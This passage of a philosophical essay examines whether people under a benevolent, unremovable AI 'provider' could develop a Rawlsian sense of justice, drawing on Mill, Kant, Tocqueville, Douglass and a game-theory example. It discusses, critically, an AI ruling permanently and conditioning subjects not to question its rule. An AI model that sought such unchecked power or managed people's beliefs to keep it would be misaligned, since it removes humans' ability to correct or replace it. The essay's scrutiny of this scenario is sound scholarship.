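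Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace a similar problem to what Rawls calls the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. Under these conditions, people's powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest, everyone is vulnerable to attack, and goods are moderately scarce. They point out that an AI system might be capable of cooperating on fair terms but have no need to. The provider, whether it is an AI or a group of people, has no need to cooperate because it can, by definition, prevail against everyone else.

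Greater generosity wouldn't solve the problem. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that people who propose terms of cooperation must think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens, rather than "as dominated or manipulated" or under pressure of an inferior position. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote this on behalf of AI workers, whom humans might one day put to work without giving them anything in return. It seems to apply just as well to humans who are given everything but have no say in decisions, since they accept their excellent terms from an inferior political position.

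Subjects could still reciprocate among themselves. Rawls's well-ordered society has no provider, so its citizens have only one another to thank for keeping the rules. People under a provider could also help their neighbours by keeping rules, such as making honest claims and being quiet at night. Their neighbours would gain less from this if the provider compensated every loss, but they would still gain something wherever supplies are limited and one household's excess leaves less for another.

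### The third law without just institutions

The third law requires institutions that are just and that everyone knows to be just. Without equal political liberty, benevolent AI rule fails the first requirement and therefore the second, since nobody can know something false.

Subjects might still believe that the regime is just. Rawls says that the justice of a society's arrangements and people's beliefs about that justice both profoundly influence their social feelings, but he doesn't try to separate the two effects. If belief has the larger effect, contented subjects might develop much as they would in a just society. That is a plausible prediction about psychology, but Rawls couldn't call such a society well-ordered, because its members' support would depend on a mistake about justice.

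The law covers only what happens when its conditions hold. It doesn't rule out a sense of justice in people from unjust societies, and some plainly acquire one. Many of the women who campaigned for the vote had grown up in societies that denied it to women. The provider's subjects can read history and philosophy, argue about religion and hear how other societies governed themselves. Some of them might reach Rawls's principles that way, but the law gives no reason to expect that most would.

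People under the provider's rule might acquire a different sense of justice instead. Under the third law, people acquire the sense of justice that corresponds to their institutions, and Rawls accepts that a different conception of justice would produce a different version of each law. He rewrites the second law for a utilitarian society, and one could rewrite the third for the provider in the same way. In that version, people who know that their institutions meet everyone's needs by fair and public rules, and who see that they and those they care about benefit, would come to want to uphold those rules.

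Rawls objects that the utilitarian version of the law gives the losers little reason for goodwill. This objection has less force where even the worst-off do well, so the rewritten law is fairly believable. Under it, people would develop a real attachment to fair shares, honest dealing and freedom of conscience, but would have no objection to a ruler nobody can remove. This partial sense of justice seems the most likely outcome among thoughtful subjects of an honest provider.

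### Mara and the repair fund

Suppose the provider divides a fixed fund for home repairs between two districts with 10,000 households each. Every household should get 1,000 credits a year. But a register lists the houses in Mara's district as older than they are, so the formula gives households there 1,200 credits and those in the other district 800. Mara, who collects old maps, spots the error. Nobody has cheated and nobody else has noticed, but correcting it will cost every household in her district, including her own, 200 credits a year.

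Rawls suggests testing whether people sincerely hold the principles they appeal to by seeing whether they apply those principles to cases they aren't involved in or, better still, to cases where they would lose. Mara's case is one where she would lose. How she responds under each morality is an inference from Rawls's descriptions.

**Authority.** If the provider has asked people to report mistakes, Mara reports this one, and feels uneasy until she has. If it hasn't, she may think it presumptuous to check its sums. If it replies that the figures will stand, she is relieved and puts the maps away. She doesn't ask whether the other district has lost anything, because she assumes the provider has thought of that.

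**Association.** Mara thinks first of her neighbours, some of whom have already ordered new roofs. Reporting the error would feel like letting them down. She would never take more than her share of the money that reaches her street, and would be ashamed if anyone thought she had. But she knows nobody in the other district, so she says nothing. If she sang in a choir with people from there, she would feel torn.

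**Principles.** Mara reports the error because the other households have a right to the money. She also tells her neighbours what she has done and why, though the conversation is unpleasant. If the provider refuses to correct the formula, she publishes the maps. She is indignant on behalf of people she has never met, and would feel guilty about keeping her 200 credits even if everyone she loved told her to.

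A competent provider would correct the register within days. If Mara has only the partial sense of justice described above, that settles the matter for her. If she has Rawls's, she has also noticed that even if the residents of the other district had found out they were getting 20% less than their due, they could only have asked for a review. They couldn't have insisted on one or voted out whoever refused it, and they still can't after the correction.

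### Why success would undermine the regime

Mara's second complaint leads to a dilemma for any provider that wants its subjects to mature morally. The argument combines Rawls's claims with inferences from them:

1. *Rawls:* People with a sense of justice are willing to work for the reform of unjust institutions, or at least not to oppose it.
2. *Rawls:* Under reasonably favourable conditions, just institutions give everyone equal political liberty.
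3. *By definition:* Benevolent AI rule denies its subjects equal political liberty.
4. *Inference:* A subject with Rawls's sense of justice has a reason to seek reform of the regime.
5. *Inference:* The better the provider is at raising such people, the less support it will have for its own rule.

The fourth step doesn't imply that every just subject will rebel. For Rawls, the duty to bring about just institutions applies only when it doesn't require too great a personal sacrifice. Mara might also reasonably fear that a botched reform would close the hospitals. But she could no longer support the regime wholeheartedly.

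For Rawls, an equilibrium is unstable when a movement away from it sets off forces inside the system that push the system further away. Support for the provider might be unstable in this way. Mara's neighbours argue about her maps, and a few come to share her second complaint. By assumption, the provider cannot lose its power, so only its subjects' willing acceptance would decline.

A provider could avoid this without censorship by making sure the complaint never occurs to anyone. Schools could teach children to be fair to their neighbours and to treat who rules as a fact to adapt to, like the weather. Rawls warns that a social system must not encourage aspirations that "it is bound to repress and disappoint", and a benevolent provider might take that as advice to keep aspirations low. It would then be holding its subjects at an earlier stage of moral development to protect their peace of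 mind.

### A provider that hands over power

A provider could take growing opposition as a sign that its subjects were ready to govern themselves, and step down, much as good parents raise children who leave home. Rawls leaves some room for such temporary rule, because he allows a society to restrict equal liberties when that is necessary to create conditions in which everyone can eventually enjoy them. A provider that took power during a famine might qualify for this exception.

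Rawls allows an exception to the priority of liberty only in conditions where people can't yet make effective use of their liberties. Once their needs are met, he thinks, their interest in liberty should take priority. A provider that meets everyone's needs therefore wouldn't qualify for the exception for long.

The provider also could not say that its subjects were too morally immature to rule. Rawls bases people's claim to equal justice on their capacity for a sense of justice, whether or not they have developed it, and he thinks almost everyone has that capacity. When people fail to develop it to the minimum degree, he blames unjust and impoverished circumstances, or chance. So if the provider's subjects were immature, the provider might have caused it.

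The promise to step down also has to be credible. The provider's subjects have only its word unless it sets a date and gives up the means to cancel it. If it does that, they can hold it to the date, and its rule is no longer benevolent AI rule as defined here. So this reply works only for a different kind of rule. The change would still be valuable, because people who could count on a handover would have a reason to learn how to govern, and could see their institutions as becoming just.

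If the provider is an AI system, the dilemma also applies to the ruler. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a future AI could have a sense of justice. An AI with a sense of justice in Rawls's meaning would be willing to reform unjust institutions, and its own rule would be the most obvious candidate for reform. An AI that intended to rule permanently would have to lack a sense of justice or hold different principles from Rawls's.

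### A public conception of justice without political equality

The other reply is to accept different principles openly. Suppose everyone agrees that the most competent provider should rule, knows that the others agree, and sees the provider keep to fair, published rules. Their sense of justice would then support the regime. This is still the partial sense of justice, except that people now also believe the provider should rule.

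Rawls considers older societies that avoided the conflict in a similar way. In a feudal or caste system, people believed that their stations belonged to a natural or divine order, so they rarely asked whether the order was just. Rawls replies that people can shape their institutions, and that a well-ordered society can't depend on their believing otherwise. The provider's subjects would have a better excuse for resignation, since they would be right that they couldn't change the regime. But the provider could change it at any time, so the arrangement would still be somebody's decision, and Mara could still ask for a justification.

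In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his later theory of international relations, Rawls counts some societies without equal political liberty as well-ordered, though in a looser sense than in his domestic theory. He calls them decent hierarchical peoples. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, identifies Oman, Qatar and Singapore as real examples. If Rawls is right about such societies, a shared idea of justice can hold people together without political equality. But he was asking which societies liberal ones should respect, not how people in decent hierarchical societies develop morally as they grow up.

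Even this looser standard excludes the provider. Rawls doesn't count benevolent absolutisms as well-ordered, although they honour human rights, because they give their members no meaningful role in political decisions. Decent hierarchical peoples don't give everyone an equal vote, but they must consult their members.

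## Does moral growth require a share in government?

Rawls's third law leaves open whether people need to take part in politics to acquire a sense of justice. If they don't, a benevolent provider does its subjects much less moral harm than it otherwise might. The best-known argument that people need a share in government comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, and Rawls borrows much of it.

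### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejects a common view of his time, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He calls it a "radical and most pernicious misconception". For the sake of argument, he grants the despot good laws, fair courts, light taxes and well-chosen officials. He adds that this is a lot to grant, because the despot would have to be all-seeing and a king has only twenty-four hours in a day. Advanced AI would remove that difficulty, since it could follow every office in every district at once.

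Mill objects that a despot's subjects would be passive, and that passive people stop caring. Most people will take the trouble to think about a public question only if they expect to use the result. Under a despot they can at most make suggestions, which nobody in charge has to read, so they stop informing themselves. They know public affairs only as someone who has never held a tool knows carpentry. Their feelings shrink as well, because "the food of feeling is action", and people with nothing to do for their country won't care about it. Even religion narrows to saving one's own soul. People are left with their material interests and, once they have enough, the amusements of private life.

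Mill expects that some ability would survive among families who manage their own business, a few scientists, and the bureaucracy. Under benevolent AI rule, AI would do the bureaucrats' work and probably much of the families' and scientists' work too.

Mill calls public duties a "school of public spirit". Someone on a jury or in a parish office has to weigh other people's interests, apply rules that exist for the general good, and work beside people who are more used to doing so. Without such duties, he thinks, people believe they owe society nothing beyond obedience, and they come to see their neighbours as rivals because they never join them in a common undertaking.

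Mill's evidence is mostly sweeping history about Greece, Rome and the supposed stagnation of "Oriental" peoples, the last of which is a prejudice of his day. People also care a great deal about things they don't control. A football supporter can be miserable for a week over a club they have no say in running. But supporters do act, by travelling to matches, singing and arguing. Feeling may therefore depend on action, as Mill claims, but the action may not have to be governing.

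Mill's examples suggest that moral growth does not require a share in national government, because the people in them learn mostly by serving on juries and in parish offices, and an AI ruler could keep both. The decisions of jurors and parish officers would have to be binding, though, because few jurors would think hard about a verdict if a more accurate machine was going to decide the case anyway.

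### A despot who allows councils and newspapers

Mill also imagines a despot who permits a free press, leaves local affairs to local people and governs with elected councils, but keeps control of taxes and the final say on everything. This is very close to the most liberal form of benevolent AI rule. Mill concedes that such a despot would remove "a considerable part of the evils" of despotism, since people could become politically active and form their own opinions.

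But the majority will eventually oppose something the despot wants. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition or live with a permanent quarrel. Mill says such a quarrel can end only when the despot submits or is replaced by somebody who will.

That prediction assumes that a people is stronger than its king in the long run. The provider's subjects would never be stronger than the provider, so the quarrel could go on indefinitely, though it seems likelier that people would tire of it. A council that lost every important argument for thirty years would probably stop attracting people who wanted to influence decisions. If the provider usually gave way, the council would have real work to do, and its members could learn much of what Mill wanted them to learn. His remaining objection would be that they held their freedom "on sufferance".

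Mill also argues that a despot can't both educate people properly and keep them content. People who use their abilities come to want to use them more freely, so he thinks any real education eventually makes them claim control over their own lives. As an example, he notes that Jesuits had taught the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century. Some slaveholders feared the same effect. Frederick Douglass recalls in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845) that his master, Mr. Auld, stopped Mrs. Auld from teaching him to spell because learning "would forever unfit him to be a slave".

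This gives a psychological reason for the reform dilemma, in which a provider loses support by raising people to be just. It is a tendency at most, since many well-educated people have served autocrats without complaint, some enthusiastically.

### Despotism as a preparation for freedom

Mill did defend some despots. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), reconstruct his theory of how an enlightened ruler could lead a people to self-government:

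1. An absolute ruler teaches people obedience and steady work.
2. General laws replace personal commands, so people manage more of their own affairs and become prudent and self-controlled.
3. The ruler sides with them against local lords, which teaches them to resist tyranny, and invites their representatives to advise on national questions.
4. The people take over, and the despot is no longer necessary.

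Mill divided humanity into civilised and "barbarian" peoples, and used this division to defend British rule in India. Even on its own terms, his argument wouldn't justify the provider's rule, because he allowed despotism only over people whom persuasion and free discussion couldn't improve, and the provider's subjects can read, publish and argue.

The theory is more useful for explaining how people learn prudence. Chiu and Taylor illustrate the second stage with a peasant who has secure land at a fixed rent and keeps everything the land yields beyond it, and so has a reason to plan and save. Mill contrasted such peasants with Irish tenants, whose rents rose to absorb any gain, so that they gained nothing by being prudent and lost nothing by being reckless. People whose provider made good every loss would be far more comfortable than those tenants, but they might also learn that prudence makes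 little difference.

Chiu and Taylor find that Mill has only a partial answer to why a despot would prepare people to do without him. Rulers competing with nobles or foreign powers may need their people's help and give them rights to get it. The provider has no competitors, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Mill otherwise relies on the conscience and expertise of colonial administrators, though he knew how badly they could fail. In Bengal, British officials mistook hereditary rent collectors for landowners and, by treating them as such, created a parasitic class of landlords.

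Mill also observed that when Britain protected Indian princes against rebellion and invasion, their governments became either extortionate or feeble, because the protection had removed the only checks on them. The benevolent provider is by definition neither, but the example suggests that, in Mill's view, much of a despot's good conduct comes from the fear of losing power.

### Kant and Tocqueville on government as a parent

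In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant describes a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children and decides how they ought to be happy. He calls it "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler is kind. His objection concerns rights more than character. An AI ruler that lets people look for happiness in their own way partly escapes this objection, but they still depend on it being kind enough to want them to be happy.

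Kant's views don't reliably support the claim that everyone needs a share in government. He held that a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, whether or not anyone has asked them. He also thought women, servants and labourers should not have the vote, and would enjoy the law's protection as "co-beneficiaries" rather than citizens.

Kant comes closer to the question of moral growth in his essay on enlightenment, where he remarks on how comfortable immaturity is. He says that people who rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet don't need to think, and that their kindly guardians make growing up look dangerous. A single AI system could replace all three. Voters could fall into the same habit as a despot's subjects, but they could also decide to restrict the AI.

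Kant offered rulers a selfish reason to tolerate independent minds. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom* quotes a passage in which he asks how else a government could learn what it needs to know. A provider with enough data might be able to learn this without them, and so lose one of the ordinary reasons for listening to people.

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, feared that democratic nations would drift into a mild new despotism under an "immense and tutelary power". It would provide for people's security, supply their needs and manage their main concerns. Unlike a parent who prepares children for adulthood, it would keep people in "perpetual childhood".

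Tocqueville thinks most of the harm comes from control over small matters, because someone who needs permission for minor things gives way every day until it becomes a habit. He is even inclined to think freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones, if people could be sure of having one without the other. An occasional vote wouldn't repair the damage, because people who have lost the habit of running their own affairs will choose their rulers badly. He still regards rule by someone who answers to nobody as the worst form of this control, since people under an elected government can at least imagine they are obeying themselves.

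If Tocqueville is right, a provider that stayed out of small matters might damage its subjects' characters less than an elected government that interfered in them. His remedies are local bodies, voluntary associations, newspapers and courts, and a provider could allow all four. But he valued them for their power to resist government. He says an association cannot be "disposed of at pleasure", whereas the provider could dispose of one whenever it chose.

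### Rawls's ship

In section 37 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks when unequal political liberty could be just. Anyone defending it must show the people who get less that it makes their other liberties more secure. Extra income for them does not justify it. His example is Mill's proposal for plural voting, which would give better-educated people additional votes. Rawls compares the state to a ship, whose passengers let the captain steer because they believe that the captain knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. To the extent that the comparison holds, he says, plural voting may be "perfectly just".

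Rawls's discussion of a ship's passengers and Mill's plural voting probably offers the best support in his work for benevolent AI rule. The provider knows more than its subjects, wishes them well, and could promise to protect freedom of conscience better than any electorate. But the passengers have chosen their destination and can leave the ship when they arrive. Under Mill's scheme, everyone still has a vote, and the educated don't get enough extra votes to pass laws favouring their own class. Rawls was also considering small adjustments between liberties, whereas the provider abolishes equal political liberty.

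Rawls then argues that self-government has value beyond the decisions it produces. When the constitution gives people an equal voice, it confirms the sense of worth they have gained in smaller groups. Self-government also educates them. Citizens who expect to vote are expected to have opinions, and to defend these opinions they must appeal to principles that others can accept. Rawls cites Mill's view that people need this education to feel a political duty that goes beyond "mere willingness to submit to law and government". Without it, their ties may not reach past family and a few friends.

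Rawls's conclusion is more cautious than Mill's. He says political liberty strengthens people's sense of their own worth, enlarges their moral sensibilities and lays the basis for a sense of duty. He also expects only a small fraction of citizens in a well-governed state to give much time to politics. So heavy involvement can't be essential to a sense of justice, or most members of his just society would lack one.

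The distinction between standing and practice matters because a benevolent AI ruler could give its subjects plenty of practice in weighing one another's claims, but couldn't give them equal standing in government without ceasing to rule them.

### Consultation and the duty to reply

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls later imagined Kazanistan, a decent hierarchical society that gives people some political practice without equal votes. Everyone belongs to a group, and a body that includes some of the group's members speaks for it. The rulers must weigh what each body says, and officials must explain the rulers' decisions. Dissenters can reject the explanation and protest again, provided they say why it didn't satisfy them, and they are then due a fuller reply. In Kazanistan, this process has led to important reforms in the position of women.

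Officials also may not refuse to listen on the grounds that dissenters are incompetent. If they did, Rawls says, the country would be "a paternalistic regime".

The reference entry *Benevolent absolutism* (2014) argues that members of such a society couldn't voluntarily affirm its principles, even if they were just, because they have no say in political decisions. It also argues that cooperation requires people to give one another reasons as well as benefits. The first claim seems too strong, since most citizens of old democracies had no say in their constitution and many affirm it anyway. The second is better, because people who must answer an objection have to look for reasons the objector could accept. Rawls valued this practice in section 37, and it doesn't depend on votes.

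*In or Out?* (Huseby 2018) examines the awkward place of benevolent absolutisms in Rawls's theory. They aren't members in good standing of his international society, yet liberal countries are supposed neither to assist them nor to impose sanctions on them. Huseby would resolve this by counting a meaningful political role as a human right, which would make sanctions possible. On Huseby's reading, a benevolent absolutism could also become well-ordered, in the looser international sense, by setting up a system of consultation like Kazanistan's. Since the people wouldn't need the power to remove their rulers, a provider could make this change and stay in control.

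Rawls believes that consultation helps make law a source of real moral duties rather than a set of commands backed by force. Huseby notes an objection based on the work of the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that legitimate authority can have several sources. Even under a benevolent absolutism, people might have a duty to obey a law because it protects someone's moral rights or because ignoring it would make society unstable. Huseby replies that these duties may still be too patchy and fragile for the society to count as decent.

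The objection is sound but limited. Someone who takes another household's share of a repair fund wrongs that household, whoever wrote the rules. So the provider's subjects would have real duties of justice, and people who took them seriously wouldn't be mistaken. But they would owe these duties to one another, and could fulfil them all without accepting that the provider had any right to rule.

An AI provider could be very good at consultation, since it could answer two million people separately, patiently and at whatever length they liked. But it might consult them for the wrong reasons. Rawls notes that in some Islamic institutions, the real purpose of consultation was often to secure loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was.

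Human officials who call dissenters incompetent are usually making an excuse, but a superintelligent provider might be right. Its subjects would then be unable to tell whether a simplified account of its reasons was fair or merely soothing.

### Pandering to a friendly AI

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that human subjects of a friendly superintelligence would be like the pets of a kind owner. Like Rost's, the argument builds on Pettit's idea of domination as an unchecked power to interfere. Sparrow says a government's power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that the government has to justify itself to its citizens and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. A provider that answers every complaint justifies itself but doesn't give people the power to stop it.

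Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people count as free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow also expects humans to fail this test with a superintelligence and to have "a strong incentive to pander to it", much as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them.

On this view, people are unfree under the provider whatever they do or feel. Whether they would pander to it is an empirical question, and depends on whether they think they would gain by it. By assumption, this provider is benevolent and impartial. If its subjects were certain of that, they would have no reason to flatter it. But they can't check, and everything they have depends on the provider, so a little flattery would be an easy precaution.

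Pandering would damage character in a way that Mill doesn't describe. He expects subjects to lose interest in public affairs, whereas people who pander closely follow what the ruler wants. If a household returns an overpayment, its neighbours can't tell whether its members did so because the money belonged to someone else or because they hoped to keep the provider's favour, and after enough years the members may not know either.

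A provider could reduce the temptation by following fixed public rules and ignoring praise. Subjects might still pass the eyeball test with one another, perhaps more easily than people do now, since none of them would depend on a boss or a landlord.

### People who had no vote

People can develop a sense of justice without a share in government, as many enslaved people and women denied the vote did.

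In 1835 Frederick Douglass, then enslaved in Maryland, ran a secret Sunday school that taught other enslaved people to read. At one point more than forty pupils came, all risking a whipping. He and his friends on the farm consulted one another before doing anything important that might affect the group. When he decided at the start of 1836 to attempt an escape, he thought he had a duty to give them the chance to come too.

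Douglass's master that year, William Freeland, was the kindest he ever had. Freeland fed his workers properly, let them rest at night and never struck Douglass. Under a brutal master Douglass had mostly wanted relief, but once he was fed and rested he began to think seriously about becoming his own master. His experience was the reverse of Mill's belief that in an advanced country a good despotism saps people's energies more than a bad one.

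The example of one remarkable man can't settle the matter, and Freeland was benevolent only by comparison with other slaveholders. Still, the case is evidence against the assumption that comfort makes people stop wanting a say in how they are ruled.

Many women who campaigned for the vote had already taken part in politics without it. In the United States, many came from the anti-slavery movement, where they had run societies, raised money and gathered petitions. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott met in 1840 at an anti-slavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. Eight years later they helped organise the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York. Many of these campaigners lived comfortably and had worked for the rights of strangers before they organised for their own.

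So a legal share in government isn't necessary for moral growth. But these examples show what is possible and are weak evidence of what is usual, because historical accounts focus on the campaigners. Plenty of women took no part, and some organised against the vote. The campaigners also had much of what Mill prescribes, since they worked together on projects whose success depended on them. And because they had opponents, they had to work out which principles they were appealing to and defend those principles in public.

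A benevolent AI government would leave people's associations alone and might even fund them, but people would have less need of them. Frederick Douglass's school mattered because nobody else would teach the forty enslaved people who attended it, whereas under the AI every child would already have an excellent tutor.

Opposition to an AI ruler would also be legal, but it would lack some of its usual causes. Opponents could object only to having no say in government, whereas abolitionists could point to the whipping of enslaved people. The suffragist movement suggests that lacking a say can be enough to move some comfortable people to oppose a government, but suffragists could compare themselves with men who voted. Under an AI ruler, no one would have a vote to compare with, so the exclusion might feel less like an insult.

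The largest difference is that the earlier movements could win. Douglass could reach the free states, and eventually did, and the suffragists could persuade legislatures. Under a provider that nobody can ever remove, opponents can hope only to persuade the provider. Some people will keep up a hopeless cause, but it seems unlikely that many would, or that they would teach their children to.

### Four arrangements

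Taking part in government therefore seems helpful for moral growth but not strictly necessary, while some shared work with real consequences seems much harder to do without. How much of this work a provider leaves to people depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose a city of two million needs a reservoir, and the best site is a valley where 300 people live. The table compares four ways of deciding, with entries inferred from the arguments above.

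| Arrangement | How it handles the reservoir | What subjects can practise | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | The provider floods the valley and rehouses everyone well | Kindness to the families who have to move | Any practical reason to ask whether the decision was fair |
| Published reasons | It also publishes the alternatives, the costs and the principle it applied | Judging the decision and arguing about it with one another | Anyone who has to listen |
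| Consultation with a duty to reply | Representatives of the valley and the city object, and the provider must answer them, more than once if necessary | Speaking for a group, in terms the other side could accept | Any power to decide when the reply doesn't convince them |
| Local self-government under a final veto | An elected regional council chooses the site, and the provider may cancel its choice | Settling conflicting claims and answering for the result | Any assurance that the decision will stand, and any say over the veto |

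All four are compatible with benevolent AI rule, because the provider could withdraw any of them. Experiments on voice can help show how much people gain from being heard when it doesn't change the outcome.

The step from consultation to local self-government is probably the most important for moral growth. People who are only consulted can ask for both the reservoir and the valley, but council members have to choose between them and explain their decision to 300 people who are about to lose their homes. Mill thought that even the smallest public function was useful, and serving on such a council would be a fairly large one.

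Much would depend on how the provider used its veto. If it stepped in only to protect basic rights, it would resemble a constitutional court, although citizens of a democracy can amend their constitution. If it cancelled every decision that fell short of the best, council members would again learn to pander, by guessing what it wanted and voting for that. A benevolent provider would often be tempted to do this, because its own plan would nearly always be better than the council's. To leave the council a real choice, the provider would have to let the council put a reservoir in the wrong place now and then, even though some of its subjects would suffer for it.

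## Would keeping a sense of justice be good for the subjects themselves?

Some subjects would probably acquire a sense of justice anyway, through their families, friends or reading. Rawls's problem of congruence is whether being just is good for the just person, and it isn't obvious that it would be good for these subjects. People with a sense of justice pass up chances to gain by cheating, and under a provider they may also spend their lives objecting to a system that will never change.

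### What Rawls asks in section 86

Keeping a sense of justice is often plainly not good for the person who has it. As the reference entry *Congruence* (2015) points out, people who stick to their principles in the face of serious wrongdoing may lose their lives. Rawls considers a much easier case in section 86 of *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines a member of a well-ordered society who already has a sense of justice, and who knows that the institutions are just and that everyone else is just and will stay so. He asks whether this person, on careful reflection, would choose to keep their sense of justice and let it govern all their other plans.

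Rawls isn't trying to convert egoists, who may act as a just person does when it benefits them but can't do so for the just person's reasons. He also rules out deciding case by case whether to act justly. Nobody can keep a sense of justice while being ready to cheat whenever the gain is large enough, because "a just person is not prepared to do certain things". Since people can change their deepest aims only gradually, their choice has to cover a long stretch of their lives.

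Rawls looks for reasons why being just is good for people, without assuming that they want above all to be just. If they did, he says, the answer would be trivial, because being just would give them what they want. He relies instead on his "thin theory of the good", in which a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully about them. The theory draws on general facts about what human beings need and enjoy, and it is "thin" because it contains no principles of justice. The desire to be just therefore counts only as far as it serves other things people want, much as someone might value running only for their health.

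The political philosopher Brian Barry thought Rawls had no need to show that being just is good for the just person. Chow (2006), in *Congruence, Rationality and Teleology*, discusses his example of someone who would love to travel round the world but could only pay for it dishonestly. An honest person stays at home and still believes the trip would have been good for them. Barry complains that Rawls requires them to persuade themselves that it wouldn't have been good for them. Chow replies that Rawls never denied that people can act from duty alone, but doubted that a society should rely on it, because justice can demand large sacrifices and people will want to know why they should make them.

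That explains why Rawls cared about congruence, but Barry's point still applies to the provider's subjects. Some of them would keep a sense of justice even if it turned out to be bad for them.

### Guilt and fines

Suppose two households draw on the same stock of timber, and each can report its needs honestly or exaggerate them. The table shows what a household gets.

| | The other household is honest | The other household cheats |
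|---|---|---|
| **It is honest** | 3 | 0 |
| **It cheats** | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other household does, a household gets 1 more by cheating than by being honest. If both follow their interests, both cheat and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both were honest. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory.

Guilt can make honesty the best reply to an honest neighbour. Cheating an honest neighbour returns 4 and honesty returns 3, but if cheating makes a household feel bad to the value of 2, the return from cheating falls to 2. A fine can have the same effect. A 15% chance of a fine of 10 lowers the expected return from cheating to 2.5, and any expected fine above 1 is enough.

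An observer would see the same honest reports from both kinds of household for twenty years. When the inspections stop, the household that feared the fine cheats because it can now get 4 by doing so, while the household that feels guilt stays honest because cheating would still get it only 2.

A provider could make its fines so mild that people barely noticed them. An inspector who catches one cheat in fifty has to fine them more than 50 times what they gained to deter anyone, whereas a provider that catches ninety-nine in a hundred could fine them 1.02 times what they gained. Its subjects might sincerely believe that they were honest by nature, even if the fines were what kept them from cheating.

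Guilt is also less reliable than this suggests, because it partly depends on other people. Rawls thinks that even people with a sense of justice will cooperate only if they believe others will do their part. Suppose households with a sense of justice feel guilty about cheating an honest neighbour but not a dishonest one, and let *p* be the chance that the neighbour is honest. Such a household then gets 3*p* on average from honesty and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from cheating, so it does better by being honest only if *p* is more than one half.

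Now suppose that 60% of the households in a district have been honest only because of the fines. When enforcement stops, *p* falls to 0.4. A just household can expect 1.2 from honesty and 1.4 from cheating, so it too has a reason to cheat. If 70% of the households had been just, each of them could have expected 2.1 from honesty and 1.7 from cheating, and would have had no reason to change.

In practice people have to guess these proportions. Rawls thinks a society benefits greatly when it is public knowledge that its citizens have a sense of justice, and he would keep some penalties mainly so that people can trust one another. The provider's subjects would be very sure how their neighbours will behave but would know very little about their motives.

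Weithman (2010), in *Why Political Liberalism?*, reads Rawls's work on stability as an attempt to escape this dilemma without a sovereign who alters the payoffs from outside. On this reading, just institutions shape people's characters so that they care little about what they could gain by free-riding. Their payoff from free-riding is then less than 4, even before subtracting any guilt they would feel.

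None of this shows that a sense of justice is good for the person who has it. If a doctor could painlessly remove a household's capacity for guilt, that household, living among honest neighbours, could collect 4 instead of 3 whenever nobody was looking. It has a good reason to refuse the operation only if it gets something from its sense of justice that is worth more than the money it gives up. Under a provider who sees nearly everything, subjects would rarely have a chance to cheat unseen, so staying honest would cost them very little. Rawls names four things that people get in return, and each depends to some extent on the society they live in.

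### The strain of pretending

People who gave up their sense of justice in a well-ordered society would have to pretend they still had it. They would have to take precautions and would lose some of their spontaneity. Rawls admits that in most actual societies these drawbacks may be small, because unjust institutions and other people's shabby behaviour make one's own deceits easier to live with.

Subjects would have part of this excuse, since their regime is unjust even if their neighbours are decent. They would also have less to hide than a free rider in Rawls's society, who cheats in secret, because a purely prudent subject under close monitoring follows the rules. Such a subject deceives friends only about why he or she follows them, which friends seldom ask.

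The strain might fall even on people who are just. Someone with a full sense of justice thinks the provider has no right to rule alone. A benevolent provider wouldn't punish anyone for saying so, but neighbours might find it ungrateful. A person who depends on the provider for their home and income might also prefer to sound more contented than they are. They would no longer have to pretend if they stopped caring about political equality.

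### Friends, and people who aren't friends

Rawls also thinks that wanting to treat friends fairly is as much a part of caring about them as enjoying their company. So nobody who needs friends could give up justice altogether, but they might try being fair to their friends and cheating everyone else. Rawls replies that in a well-ordered society people's ties extend widely, and that cheats usually can't choose their victims. If someone dodges their taxes, for example, their friends lose along with everyone else.

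The loss to friends can be tiny, though. In a city of a million people, someone who dodges 1,000 credits in tax costs each friend a thousandth of a credit. Rawls's argument therefore depends on people also caring about their fellow citizens and their institutions, which he expects only when all three of his psychological laws are fully effective. Under the provider, the third law doesn't work in the form he gave it. Good records might also make it easier for people to choose whom they harm. Mara's neighbours, for example, could keep their extra 200 credits knowing that their friends lost nothing.

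Rawls has a better argument, in which he compares justice with love. Just people may suffer great losses for justice, as people who love may be ruined by their attachments. Yet few people conclude that they should stop loving, and Rawls writes that "the loves that may hurt the least are not the best loves". If love is worth its risks in a world where people betray each other, then a sense of justice should be worth its risks in a society where everyone else is just.

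This argument carries over well to subjects' dealings with one another, because their neighbours mostly keep the rules and nobody goes hungry for being honest. It carries over badly to their concern for just institutions. People who love risk things going wrong, whereas subjects who care deeply about political equality know they will be disappointed for the rest of their lives.

### Orchestras, games and the shared life of a society

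Another of Rawls's reasons rests on the Aristotelian Principle, the principle that, other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the more developed or complex those abilities are. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess. People keep improving until the strain of further practice outweighs the extra pleasure. They also enjoy watching others do difficult things well and want to be able to do the same. Rawls calls this the principle's companion effect.

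The principle describes a tendency, and Rawls allows for exceptions. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that if that really is the man's nature, counting grass is his good.

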